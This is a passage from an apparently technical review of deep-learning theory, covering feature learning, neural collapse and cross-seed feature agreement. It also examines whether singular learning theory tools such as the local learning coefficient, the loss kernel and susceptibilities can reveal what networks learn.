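where $\nabla_h f_i$ is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the layer's input and $s$ is a positive power. The matrix in brackets is the average gradient outer product. According to the ansatz, a layer amplifies the directions to which the network's output is most sensitive. The formula contains neither the loss nor the weight decay.

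For the copying network, the two agree only if $s = ½$. The output's sensitivity to the input is $ab = 0.99$, so the bracket is $0.99^2$, and its square root is 0.99, which equals $a^2$. Boix-Adsera and colleagues show that a linear network with $L$ layers needs $s = 1/L$, so the right power depends on the architecture, whereas the theorem has no such setting to adjust.

They tested both on ReLU networks with five hidden layers, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on CIFAR-10. At the end of training, the two sides of the theorem generally correlated more closely than the two sides of the ansatz. For most of the CIFAR-10 run, though, the theorem's correlation was low, and it rose sharply only near the end. We should expect this of an equation that holds at fixed points, but it means the theorem can't explain how the features formed. The networks also fit their data almost exactly. The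 theorem gives no guarantee for ImageNet classifiers and language models, because their gradients don't vanish.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues also constructed a dataset on which the ansatz fails. The target is $0.02\,x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$, and all but about one input in 100,000 is (1, 1, 0, 0). At that input, only $x_1$ and $x_2$ affect the output, so the ansatz predicts that the weights will concentrate on them. But to fit the rare inputs, the network must also compute $x_3x_4$, which needs larger weights because its coefficient is 50 times larger. After a million training steps, the cosine similarity with the actual $W^\top W$ was 0.994 for the theorem's prediction and less than 0.068 for the ansatz's.

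Choosing between the theorem and the ansatz hardly affects accuracy on ordinary data. A recursive feature machine uses a learned matrix to stretch inputs along useful directions, then predicts by comparing a new input with the training examples. It usually updates this matrix to satisfy the ansatz, but Boix-Adsera and colleagues made a version that uses the theorem instead. Across 120 small tabular datasets, their version averaged 85.2% accuracy and the usual one 85.1%, while a similar method that learns no features averaged 83.7%.

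### When late training finds individual features

For some networks, theorists can prove much more. In *How does Gradient Descent Learn Features*, Zhou and Ge (2024) generate data with a small "teacher" network of ReLU neurons and train a wider "student" network to match its outputs. The teacher's neurons respond to only a few directions in a high-dimensional input. They prove that a single gradient step is enough for the student to find the subspace containing those directions, and that late in training every student neuron either lines up with one of the teacher's neurons or shrinks to zero.

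The late stage matters because a subspace is much less informative than the directions in it. If the student's first layer stopped learning after finding the subspace, it would need neurons pointing in almost every direction within that subspace, and the number of neurons would grow steeply with the accuracy required. If the layer keeps learning, its neurons can still change direction, and the width it needs depends only on the teacher.

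In this setting, the weights end up containing the individual features that generated the data. A linear network couldn't do this, since its hidden layer can rotate freely. ReLU removes that freedom, because rotating the values before a ReLU changes what comes out. (One ambiguity remains. $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$ differ only by $z$, which the student can supply through a separate linear term, so a neuron may point the opposite way.)

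The proof assumes Gaussian inputs, teacher neurons that point in clearly different directions, and a teacher that the student can match perfectly. It also relies on a modified training procedure. Between the first step and the late stage, the algorithm fixes the neurons' directions and solves a simpler problem for their strengths, because nobody has proved that training both layers together gets through this middle part. The late stage repeatedly halves the weight decay, letting the student settle each time. The proof shows that convergence can single out features, but real data doesn't come with a teacher network whose neurons we could look for.

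### Neural collapse

In classifiers, convergence strongly constrains the last layer. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training image classifiers that already labelled essentially every training image correctly. Across three families of architecture and seven datasets, the last-layer activations for images of the same class converged towards a single point. The class averages, measured from the overall average, approached equal lengths, with equal angles between each pair. Each class's output weights also lined up with its average. The researchers called this neural collapse.

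The equal angles follow from the symmetry. Let $m_1,\dots,m_K$ be the class averages, scaled to length 1, with the same cosine $c$ between every pair. They add up to zero because we measure them from the overall average, so

$$0 = \Big\|\sum_k m_k\Big\|^2 = K + K(K-1)\,c, \qquad c = -\frac{1}{K-1}.$$

With ten classes, the cosine between any two is −1/9, an angle of about 96 degrees. This is as far apart as all the classes can be at once. The squared length of the sum of $K$ equal-length vectors can't be negative, so their average pairwise cosine can't be below $-1/(K-1)$.

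The fixed-point equation for $W$ explains why the output weights line up. Suppose the classes are equally common, each image's activation equals its class average, and the network gives the right class a probability of $1-q$ while spreading $q$ evenly over the others. With cross-entropy loss, $\delta_i$ is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. Putting this into the equation gives the output weights for class $k$:

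$$w_k = \frac{1}{K\lambda}\Big(q\,m_k - \frac{q}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq k} m_j\Big) = \frac{q}{\lambda(K-1)}\,m_k .$$

The last step uses the fact that the averages add up to zero. Each class's weights therefore point exactly along its average.

Many proofs of collapse treat the last-layer activations as variables that training can set freely, ignoring the layers that produce them. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021) proved that, in this simplified model with weight decay, every minimum is collapsed and all other fixed points are saddles. Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues (2024) extended the theory to complete networks with a wide first layer and several linear layers at the end. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli showed in 2024 that, when the model includes several of the earlier layers, collapse in all of them is generally not the best solution, because weight decay favours arrangements that use fewer dimensions.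 In 2025 they proved that the best solutions of regularised residual networks and transformers do approach collapse as depth increases.

Language models can't collapse in this exact form. Equal angles between $K$ classes require at least $K-1$ dimensions, and GPT-2 predicts one of about 50,000 word pieces using activations with 768 dimensions. Many texts can also be followed by several different words, so they don't belong to one class. Wu and Papyan (2024) found that larger and longer-trained language models moved towards a relaxed version of collapse.

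We wouldn't learn much about concepts even from complete collapse, because the labels determine the collapsed arrangement. In it, "cat" is as far from "dog" as it is from "truck". If we merged cats and dogs into a single "pet" class and rebalanced the data, the nine remaining classes would again be equally far apart. Zhu, Ding and colleagues also observed collapse in sufficiently wide networks trained on CIFAR-10 with random labels, where the classes don't correspond to anything a person could name.

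Concepts that nobody labelled show up in the small variation that remains after activations collapse. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after merging its ten classes into broader ones. The activations seemed to have collapsed onto the broader classes, but a clustering algorithm could still largely recover the original ten from them. So the network kept distinctions that weren't in its labels, and the theory of collapse doesn't predict which distinctions a network will keep.

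### Do trained weights share a subspace?

If convergence determined features, separate runs should agree. Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, argue that networks with the same architecture end up in a shared low-dimensional subspace of weights, largely regardless of their starting weights, data or task. They analysed more than 1,200 models, including 500 vision transformers, 50 copies of LLaMA-3-8B and 500 adapters for Mistral-7B. (An adapter leaves a pretrained matrix unchanged and adds a small update to it, the product of two thin matrices.)

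The method works on one layer at a time. In its simplest form, it takes the corresponding weight matrix from each model, stacks the rows into one matrix, subtracts the average row and computes a singular value decomposition. It keeps the fewest directions that account for a chosen share of the variance. Projecting a model's weights onto those directions shows how much of the model they capture.

For the Mistral adapters, 16 or fewer directions held most of the variance in every layer. Kaushik and colleagues also projected five vision transformers from outside the collection onto a 16-dimensional subspace, which lowered the models' average accuracy from 91.3% to 87.8%. As a control, they rebuilt adapters without the leading directions, and these did far worse.

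The number of models mattered a lot. On nine tasks the method hadn't seen, the original adapters scored 73.7 on a measure of overlap with reference answers. Adapters rebuilt from directions found in 50 others scored 55.8, and the score rose to 66.1 with 150 others and 72.3 with 450.

The main problem is that so many of the models share a starting point. All the Mistral adapters modify the same pretrained model, and the LLaMA models are fine-tuned copies of one original. Suppose that $W_m = W_0 + \Delta_m$, where $W_0$ is the common start and $\Delta_m$ is a small change. Subtracting a single average row leaves most of $W_0$ in every copy. The decomposition will then find the leading directions of $W_0$, counted once per model, even if the changes have nothing in common. In their theoretical analysis, Kaushik and colleagues remove $W_0$ by subtracting the average model instead, but they acknowledge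 that their actual algorithm differs. The adapters avoid this particular problem because they contain only the changes. But updates to one pretrained model could easily resemble each other even if independent training runs end up in different places.

Networks trained from scratch provide a stronger test. Kaushik and colleagues used nine such ResNet-50s, trained on datasets that ranged from house numbers to medical scans. They rebuilt five of the networks, each using only directions found in the other eight. The originals averaged 81.0% accuracy. The rebuilt versions reached 77.9% when the directions covered 80% of the variance, and 80.4% when they covered 90%.

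This is less impressive than it sounds because, for convolutional layers, the method looks for common patterns among single spatial kernels rather than whole weight matrices. A 3 × 3 kernel has nine numbers, so the subspace has at most nine dimensions. Of the 52 layers in the analysis, 36 have 1 × 1 kernels, which are single numbers and leave nothing to compress. The result therefore shows that 3 × 3 kernels in different networks have similar spatial patterns, such as blurs and edges. But a detector for fur differs from one for wheels mostly in how a layer combines its many input channels, and the projection keeps those combinations separate for each network.

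Kaushik and colleagues also trained 20 networks from scratch to generate 3D shapes, one shape each. Here the method did compare matrices. Rebuilding the networks from directions covering 95% of the variance raised the average distance between the generated and true shapes from 0.051 to 0.087, though with a large spread. At least in the examples shown, the rebuilt networks had been used to find those directions, so this is a weaker test than rebuilding networks that had been left out.

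The method also doesn't match neurons between networks, so it could miss real agreement as well as exaggerate it. Two equivalent transformers from separate runs could look unrelated. *Position* (2026), which argues for generating network weights with AI, treats the hypothesis favorably but calls it "still preliminary". The strongest evidence supports a narrower claim, that models fine-tuned from a common starting point can share a compact description.

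### The same family with different frequencies

Modular addition gives a clearer answer, because researchers know what the features are. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a prime $p$, as on a clock with $p$ hours. Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small transformer does this for $p = 113$. It represents each number $x$ by $\cos(2\pi kx/p)$ and $\sin(2\pi kx/p)$ for a few frequencies $k$, then combines them using identities such as

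$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta .$$

The score for a candidate answer $c$ is a weighted sum of terms of the form

$$\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k\,(x+y-c)}{p}\Big),$$

all of which reach their maximum when $c$ is the correct remainder. One frequency would be enough in principle, but the best wrong answer would score 0.998 against 1 for the right one. Adding several frequencies widens the gap, because a wrong answer that does well on one usually does badly on another.

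The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five of the 56 distinct frequencies for $p = 113$, one of about 3.8 million possible sets of five. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks on modular addition and related problems with different random seeds. The features consistently came from the same mathematical family, but which members the networks learned, and in what order, varied from run to run.

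A symmetry of the task explains why. If we choose a number $r$ between 1 and $p-1$ and relabel every $x$ as the remainder of $rx$ after dividing by $p$, correct sums remain correct, because $rx + ry = r(x+y)$. But a wave of frequency $k$ in the new labels has frequency $rk$ in the old ones, so with a suitable $r$ any frequency can become any other. If the starting weights and the choice of training examples are random in a way that doesn't favour particular numbers, every frequency must be equally likely to appear, and only chance determines which ones a particular network learns.

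The same thing happens outside neural networks. Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained two recursive feature machines on addition modulo 61, one based on their theorem and the other on the ansatz. Both reached 100% test accuracy, and both learned matrices with repeated blocks in which each row is the previous one shifted by one place, a pattern built from periodic waves. The two matrices differed even though both machines had trained on the same half of the data. The task determines the general pattern, but the specific matrix can depend on the method and the random start.

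"A wave of frequency 14" counts as a concept because a person can name this feature and the network uses it. But a network with the feature and a network without it can both finish training on the same task with perfect accuracy. Convergence therefore doesn't determine whether a network has this concept, which is awkward for a theory in which concepts are stable states.

### Language models from different seeds

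Language models trained from different seeds behave alike in many respects. Van der Wal and colleagues (2025) released PolyPythias, which adds nine more training runs for each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Apart from a few outliers, the runs developed in very similar ways.

Individual neurons match much less across training runs. Gurnee and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds and found that only 1% to 5% of neurons had counterparts in the other models that consistently responded to the same text. The models could still share features, because a network in superposition can represent a feature as a direction involving many neurons.

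Comparing directions requires a consistent method, but sparse autoencoders often give different results from one training run to the next. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained large autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the autoencoder's seed, and found that they shared only 30% of their features. So if two language models seem to have different features, some of the difference may come from the autoencoders.

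In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They counted a feature as reappearing in another autoencoder if that autoencoder had a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders, but most features reappeared in either almost all of them or almost none.

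Removing stable features affected the language model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one. They removed more unstable features to make the comparison fair, because those features were active less often, on 0.18% of word pieces compared with 0.44% for stable features. Unstable features also tended to respond to surface details such as word fragments or punctuation, while stable ones more often responded to phrases and grammatical roles.

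The unstable features didn't recur individually, but the region they occupied did. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one autoencoder worked about as well on another. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that different runs end up with different axes for the same region, as can happen with the linear network's two modes of equal strength. By their measure, the region has an effective dimension of around 60% of the whole space, or more than 450 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so finding it again is less remarkable than finding a narrow subspace again would be. These autoencoders were all trained on the same language model, so we can't assume that stable features would also recur in a newly trained GPT-2.

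McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine separately trained Pythia language models with 70 million parameters each. An autoencoder trained on one model's activations reconstructed another's worse than a constant guess would. McCann then used one batch of text to find the rotation that best aligned the two models' activations. After this rotation, the autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of the variance, close to its performance on the original model. If this holds up, the models share much of their structure, but that structure lies along different axes in each.

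One weakness in this evidence is that explained variance depends mostly on the directions in which activations vary most, so it could be high even if two models differ in thousands of rare features. McCann also reports that the rotations look completely random, yet the autoencoders' directions match across models without any rotation, with an average cosine above 0.9. These results are hard to reconcile, because after a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the closest match among several thousand unrelated directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.2. This could happen if the autoencoders started from the same random directions and didn't move far from them. The rotation result is promising but too uncertain to rely on until the discrepancy is explained.

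Comparisons like these also depend on knowing what each seed changed. PolyPythias includes 160-million-parameter models that were supposed to separate the effect of the starting weights from that of the data order. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) finds that the original versions of the models meant to vary only the starting weights actually shared both their starting weights and their data order. Even so, a hidden trait passed between these models much less readily than the results for copies of a single model would suggest. Training runs can apparently diverge in ways that matter even when they start from the same weights.

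### What recurs

How closely the features from two runs match seems to depend on how tightly the data and architecture constrain them. In Zhou and Ge's setting, the data contains distinct directions and ReLU prevents the network from mixing them, so the same individual features recur. In modular addition, all frequencies are equivalent for the task, so runs learn the same family of features but can differ in which frequencies they use. Language models probably contain both kinds of feature. Features that are common and useful for prediction seem most likely to recur individually, while others may recur only as a region of activation space, but nobody has yet shown this convincingly across separately trained models.

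A shared subspace is the weakest kind of agreement, because many sets of features can fit inside the same one. If we know that two networks use the same 16 directions, we still don't know whether either of them recognises a dog. Similarly, if we know that a network adds with waves, we still don't know their frequencies. We can sometimes predict what kind of features a network will have from the task and the fact of convergence, but we need to examine its weights or activations to find out which ones it has.

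## Can the shape of the loss around trained weights show what was learned?

We can use the shape of the loss around trained weights to estimate how complex a network's solution is and roughly how much each part of the network matters for a task, but we can't yet use it to identify the network's concepts. The approach looks promising because some changes to the weights ruin a network while others make no difference, and the way the network solves its task partly determines which changes are harmful. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe set out in a 2009 book, offers a way to measure how freely the weights can change without raising the loss much.

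### The local learning coefficient

Take all the weight settings near a solution whose loss is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the solution's own loss. How fast does the volume of this region shrink as $\varepsilon$ gets smaller? If a single weight $u$ has the loss $u^2$, the region is an interval of width $2\sqrt\varepsilon$. If $d$ weights each have to take an exact value in this way, the volume shrinks like $\varepsilon^{d/2}$. For a network with flat or nearly flat directions, it shrinks more slowly:

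$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log \varepsilon)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), and $m$ is a whole number that usually has much less influence. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) give an equivalent definition of the LLC in bits, as the number of times the volume halves when the tolerance halves. A low LLC means many nearby weight settings are almost equally good.

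In the copying network, the low-loss region near (1, 1) is a thin strip along the curve of solutions. Its width is proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so the LLC is ½, whereas it would be 1 if the data fixed both weights. The solution at (2.06, 0.49) is more than twice as sharp and has a narrower strip, but the strip shrinks at the same rate as $\varepsilon$ decreases, so the LLC there is also ½. A network trained to double its input would have an LLC of ½ too, so we can't tell from the LLC which function the network computes.

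In a large network, nobody can measure the volume directly. Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC with a sampler called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). It starts at the trained weights $w^*$ and takes gradient steps with random noise added, while an extra force pulls it back towards $w^*$. In the long run, it should visit each weight setting with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\Big),$$

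where $L_n$ is the loss on $n$ examples, $\beta$ is the inverse temperature (higher values mean less noise) and $\gamma$ is the strength of the pull. The estimate is the average rise in loss, multiplied by $n\beta$:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\langle L_n(w)\rangle - L_n(w^*)\big).$$

Without the pull, a direction in which the loss rises as $u^2$ adds $1/(2n\beta)$ to the average loss. Steepness doesn't change this amount, because the sampler stays closer to the centre in steeper directions. Each such direction therefore contributes ½ to the estimate. A direction in which the loss rises as $u^4$ contributes ¼, and a flat one contributes nothing.

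With the pull, the answer depends on the settings. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give a formula for the case where the loss is quadratic. If the curvatures are $\mu_i$, the estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = \frac12 \sum_i \frac{n\beta\,\mu_i}{\gamma + n\beta\,\mu_i}.$$

A direction counts fully if its curvature is well above $\gamma/(n\beta)$ and hardly at all if its curvature is well below. The copying network at (1, 1) has a curvature of 2 across the strip, so the formula gives 0.48 when $\gamma/(n\beta)$ is 0.1 but only 0.08 when it is 10.

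This would matter little if some curvatures were large and the rest were zero, because a wide range of settings would then give the same count. But Ji and colleagues found no gap between large and small curvatures in Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters. Raising $n\beta/\gamma$ from 10,000 to a million increased the estimate for a typical part of the model about fifteenfold. LLC estimates from language models are therefore meaningful mainly when compared with others made at the same settings.

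### Loss against complexity

The LLC also helps determine which of several solutions Bayesian statistics favours. A Bayesian doesn't choose one weight setting but gives every setting a probability, called the posterior, which is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by $e^{-nL_n(w)}$. Within one region, only the settings with a loss within about $1/n$ of the best one keep much of their probability, and their volume is roughly $n^{-\lambda}$. The region as a whole therefore has a weight of about $e^{-nL}n^{-\lambda}$. The free energy is minus the logarithm of this weight:

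$$F_n \approx nL + \lambda \log n .$$

The region with the lowest free energy gets the largest share of the posterior. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.10 and an LLC of 5, while solution B has a loss of 0.09 and an LLC of 20.

| Examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 134.5 | 228.2 | A |
| 14,400 | 1,487.9 | 1,487.5 | About equal |
| 100,000 | 10,057.6 | 9,230.3 | B |

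With 1,000 examples, the loss term is 10 lower for B than for A, but the LLC term is 104 higher, so A is favored. The gap in the loss term grows in proportion to $n$ and the gap in the LLC term only in proportion to $\log n$, so B is favored above about 14,400 examples, where $0.01\,n = 15\log n$. If two solutions have the same loss, the one with the lower LLC is favored.

But this result describes weights drawn from a posterior, whereas training a large network with SGD follows a single path from a single starting point. Also, the $n$ in the formula is the number of examples, which stays fixed during an ordinary training run while the number of steps grows. So the formula might favour a solution that training never reaches.

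One reply, which Mandt and colleagues argued for in 2017, is that SGD with a constant step size and noisy gradients often behaves approximately like Langevin sampling. But Chaudhari and Soatto found that minibatch noise is much stronger in some directions than in others, which makes the approximation doubtful. Wang and Murfet call the link between SGD and the posterior "a hypothesis rather than a theorem". A safer reply is that the LLC is a property of the loss around the weights, however training reached them. The objection is therefore serious for predicting which solution a run will find, but much less serious for measuring a finished network with the LLC.

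### Polygons of features

To test whether this measurement has anything to do with features, we need a network whose features we already know. Elhage and colleagues introduced one in 2022, the toy model of superposition. Chen, Lau and colleagues analysed a version in 2023 that squeezes six input numbers into two hidden values and then tries to reconstruct them:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

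Each input is six numbers, one between 0 and 1 and the other five zero. These numbers are the features. Each column of $W$ gives one feature a direction in the plane, so we can draw how the network represents the features as six arrows.

At the low-loss fixed points, the arrowheads form the corners of a regular polygon. Chen, Lau and colleagues catalogued 18 of these points, including a hexagon, which represents all six features, and pentagons, which leave one out.

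| Solution | What the network does with the sixth feature | Loss | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Always outputs zero | 0.0687 | 7 |
| Pentagon with a positive bias | Always outputs its average value, 1/12 | 0.0618 | 8.5 |
| Hexagon | Gives it a direction of its own | 0.0482 | 8.5 |

We can recover these LLCs by counting the directions in parameter space that the data constrains and dividing by two. The network has 12 weights in $W$ and 6 biases. Rotating all the arrows together doesn't change the output, so the data constrains at most 17 directions, which gives 8.5. At the first pentagon, the output for the sixth feature is off and stays off after small changes to its two weights and its bias. That frees three more directions and leaves 14, for an LLC of 7.

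During training, the network moved between these polygons. The loss levelled off near one fixed point, then dropped as the network moved to another, much as in the saddle-to-saddle dynamics of linear networks. In one run, the arrows formed two kinds of square and then a pentagon. At each transition, the loss fell and the estimated LLC rose.

With the constant terms included, the free energy formula also accurately predicts when the posterior switches from pentagon to hexagon. It puts the switch at 601 examples, and sampling from the posterior placed it at around 600. With only $nL + \lambda\log n$, the predicted switch would come at about 445, so the omitted terms can matter a good deal. However, this switch happens as the dataset grows, whereas a training run changes polygon with the dataset fixed. Chen, Lau and colleagues conjecture that every transition in training has an underlying Bayesian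 transition. Their experiments are consistent with this but don't establish it.

The toy model comes close to the original idea of stable states that hold concepts, because each polygon represents a particular set of features. But we can identify those features from the arrows and not from the LLC. The hexagon and the second pentagon have the same LLC, although one represents a feature that the other leaves out. A pentagon without the first feature also has the same LLC as one without the sixth, because the features are interchangeable.

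### Stages of training and grokking

Language models have no arrows to look at, so a curve of the LLC over training might be a useful sign that something has changed inside. Hoogland and colleagues measured such curves for small transformers, including a language model with 3 million parameters. Changes in the LLC corresponded to new linguistic abilities, and the curves also helped them work out when certain circuits (groups of components that carry out a computation together) were forming. A bend in the curve only shows when something changed, so to learn which ability has appeared, someone has to test the model's behaviour or look at its components.

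Researchers have also used the LLC to study grokking, in which a network memorises its training data, does badly on new data for a long time, and then suddenly starts to generalise. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, propose that the network first reaches a memorising solution with a high LLC and later moves to a generalising solution with a lower one. They trained networks on addition modulo 53 and averaged the results over 100 random seeds. Each network had one hidden layer of neurons that square their input.

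The estimated LLC rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen sums improved, while training accuracy hardly changed. The estimates used only the training data, so the shape of the training loss was enough to reveal a related change. The trace of the Hessian, which measures total curvature, changed in almost the same way during the transition. They diverged only after the network had generalised, when the LLC kept falling but the trace began to rise. The LLC estimate adds little to this simpler measure as a signal of grokking itself, but it seems to reflect a later simplification of the network that the trace does not.

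Cullen and colleagues' formulas support their account less well than these curves do. For a generalising network with $K$ hidden neurons, they derive an LLC of $\tfrac12K(3p-1)$, where $p$ is the modulus, which gives 80,896 for the 1,024 neurons of the main experiment. For the memorising solution, they give a range from $\tfrac12p(2p-1)$ to $\tfrac12pK$, or roughly 2,800 to 27,100. Taken at face value, the formulas give the memorising solution the lower LLC, the opposite of what their account predicts.

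The two formulas aren't really comparable, because the one for memorising is for a frozen hidden layer and counts only the output weights. Cullen and colleagues also point out that a trained network may have a lower LLC than their formula predicts, for example if it uses fewer distinct neurons. It would have to use fewer than about 340 of the 1,024 for its LLC to fall below the top of the memorising range. But in their experiments the final LLC grew steadily with network width, which they take as a sign that wider networks do use their extra neurons. The evidence that the LLC falls therefore comes from the measurements, and the theory doesn't yet explain it.

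Learning a feature raises the LLC in the toy model, while learning to generalise lowers it here, so the direction of a change doesn't reliably show what the network has learned. The LLC also can't distinguish one set of periodic features from another. Relabelling the numbers turns one frequency into another but only shuffles the weights, so the loss over all possible sums keeps its shape and the LLC stays the same.

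### Weak patterns in the data

The LLC is defined only at a minimum of the loss. Language models don't reach one, and Cai and colleagues found negative curvature throughout pretraining. Yet LLC estimates for language models are stable. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, suggest that this is because the estimates describe the loss on a simplified version of the data, without its weaker patterns. The weights could plausibly be at a minimum of that simplified loss.

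To define a pattern, they represent a language as a table with a column for each context $x$, a row for each continuation $y$, and the probability $q(y|x)$ in each cell. They take a singular value decomposition of this table, weighting common contexts more heavily than rare ones. Each component is a data mode, which pairs a set of contexts with a set of continuations.

The simplest data mode is a pair in which $y$ always follows $x$ and never follows anything else. Its strength is $\sqrt{q(x)}$, so the strength is 0.01 if the context has probability one in 10,000, and 0.001 if it has probability one in a million. Contexts that share a continuation can form a mode together. Chen and Murfet decomposed tables from the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia, though without the weighting that their theory requires. One mode pairs "in response", "in order" and "were subjected" with the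 word "to". Another pairs an opening bracket and a roman numeral with a closing bracket.

A person could name many of these modes, and a good language model has to make the predictions they describe. But the modes are properties of the data, so finding one in the Pile doesn't show that a particular network has learned it, or how.

Chen and Murfet then remove all the modes below some strength and take the valid probability distribution closest to the original that uses only the remaining modes. They prove that an LLC estimate from the original data will be close to one from the simplified data if switching between the two barely changes the loss or its gradient anywhere the sampler goes.

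The result follows largely from these assumptions. If removing the weak modes hardly affects the sampler's steps or the losses it records, the estimate should stay almost the same. Chen and Murfet give reasons to believe that real networks are insensitive in this way, such as a limited capacity to memorise rare pairs, but they don't measure it.

The theorem also applies only when the curvature of the loss is low enough. With settings that researchers have used on a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters ($n\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 300$), the curvature must be below 30. Chen and Murfet cite a small ResNet whose largest curvature was about 150 at the end of training, and they found no estimates for large transformers. So the theorem may not cover the models it was written for, although the explanation behind it could still be right.

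If it is right, raising the inverse temperature $\beta$ lets weaker modes affect the estimate, and lowering $\beta$ leaves only the strongest. A network could also learn or forget something rare, such as the name of a minor river, without any visible change in its LLC.

### Which inputs depend on the same weights

A single number for the whole network can't say much about individual concepts. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, get more out of the same kind of sampling by recording the loss on each input separately. For two inputs $z$ and $z'$, the loss kernel is the covariance of their losses as the weights move around:

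$$K(z,z') = \mathrm{Cov}_w\big[\ell(z;w),\,\ell(z';w)\big].$$

Suppose one weight affects only addition problems and another affects only division problems. Moving the first weight makes all the addition losses rise and fall together. If the two weights move independently, the covariance between the loss on an addition problem and the loss on a division problem is zero.

Adam and colleagues tested this on a two-layer transformer that had learned both addition and division modulo 97. Among 10,000 inputs, covariances between inputs from different tasks clustered around zero, while those between inputs from the same task were much larger. A single axis computed from the average rises in loss separated the tasks with a score of 0.931, meaning that it puts a randomly chosen addition problem and division problem in the right order 93% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

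The test was easy because the two tasks used separate sets of input symbols. Each task therefore had its own input weights, which alone would produce some separation even if the tasks shared everything after the first layer. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the network uses independent mechanisms.

They also computed the kernel for 10,000 photographs and Inception-v1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. Photographs with highly correlated losses often shared a texture, shape, colour or layout. On a larger scale, the correlations resembled the structure of WordNet, a hierarchy of English words from which ImageNet takes its labels. Animals were separate from objects, and dogs, birds and insects formed their own groups. When Adam and colleagues drew a map of the images, they ignored links between images with the same label, so identical labels alone don't explain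 the groups on the map. But similar classes compete for the same predictions, which probably accounts for some of the resemblance.

The kernel had no clear structure before training. Animals and objects separated first, then groups such as dogs, and then finer distinctions. The linear network learned its modes in the same order.

The loss kernel comes much closer to identifying concepts than the LLC does. A cluster of dog photographs suggests that the network processes them with some of the same weights. But the cluster doesn't show which weights, or whether the shared property is "dog", "fur" or "photographed on grass".

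### Which components respond

Susceptibilities connect inputs to particular components. In physics, a susceptibility is the response of a system to a small outside force, such as the change in a material's magnetisation when someone applies a magnetic field. Here the force is a slight shift in the training data. To measure the susceptibility of one attention head, researchers freeze the rest of the network, let the sampler move only that head's weights, and compute

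$$\chi_{xy} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big[L(w)-L(w^*),\;\ell_{xy}(w)-L(w)\big]$$

for each word piece $y$ in its context $x$. The result is negative when disturbances to the head that raise the overall loss raise the loss on this word piece even more.

Baker and colleagues (2025) computed these values for all 16 heads of the 3-million-parameter model that Hoogland and colleagues had trained. They arranged the values in a matrix and computed its principal components. The second linked repeated sequences in the text to the induction circuit, the heads that help a model continue such sequences. The match is imperfect, because the pattern in the data contrasts repeated sequences with word endings. In larger models, Gordon and colleagues (2026) found that half of the susceptibility clusters from a 14-million-parameter Pythia model matched sparse autoencoder features from a 70-million-parameter one. This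 is the most direct link so far between the geometry of the loss and individual features, although the clusters and features came from different models.

Wang and Murfet reverse the calculation in a method they call patterning. They choose a desired change in a component, then use susceptibilities to solve for the change in the data that should produce it. They multiplied the training weight of the word pieces most closely tied to the induction circuit by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and retrained the 3-million-parameter model four times for each multiplier.

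Induction heads almost entirely failed to form with a weight of 0, and formed earlier with weights of 2 and 4. Models trained with the normal weight usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those trained with a weight of 4 often had three. This shows that susceptibilities pick out data that matters for the circuit. The intervention's success is less surprising, because a network is unlikely to learn to continue repeated phrases if training doesn't reward it. A simple rule that selects repeated phrases might work just as well.

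A second experiment tested the LLC itself. The task is to decide whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. The training data contains no strings like "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but aren't correctly nested. A network can get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by only counting brackets. Testing it on the excluded strings shows which method it uses, because a network that only counts will accept them.

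Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find examples that should raise the LLC of one solution more than that of the other. They then generated more examples of the same kind and trained 100 new networks on each dataset.

| Training data | Predicted effect on the LLC | Measured effect on the LLC | Average accuracy on the excluded strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| With added strings that are almost nested | Rises for nesting networks | As predicted | 0.004 |
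| With added strings that have almost equal counts | Rises for counting networks | Falls for all, most for nesting networks | 0.497 |

All 100 networks in the second row of the table learned to count. The data in the third row produced more networks that check the nesting, as intended, but changed the LLC differently than predicted, though the LLC gap between the two solutions still moved in the predicted direction. Wang and Murfet suggest that their changes to the data were too large for the theory, which describes small changes. In both cases, the solution whose relative LLC fell became more common under SGD, which is some evidence that SGD and the posterior favor the same solutions.

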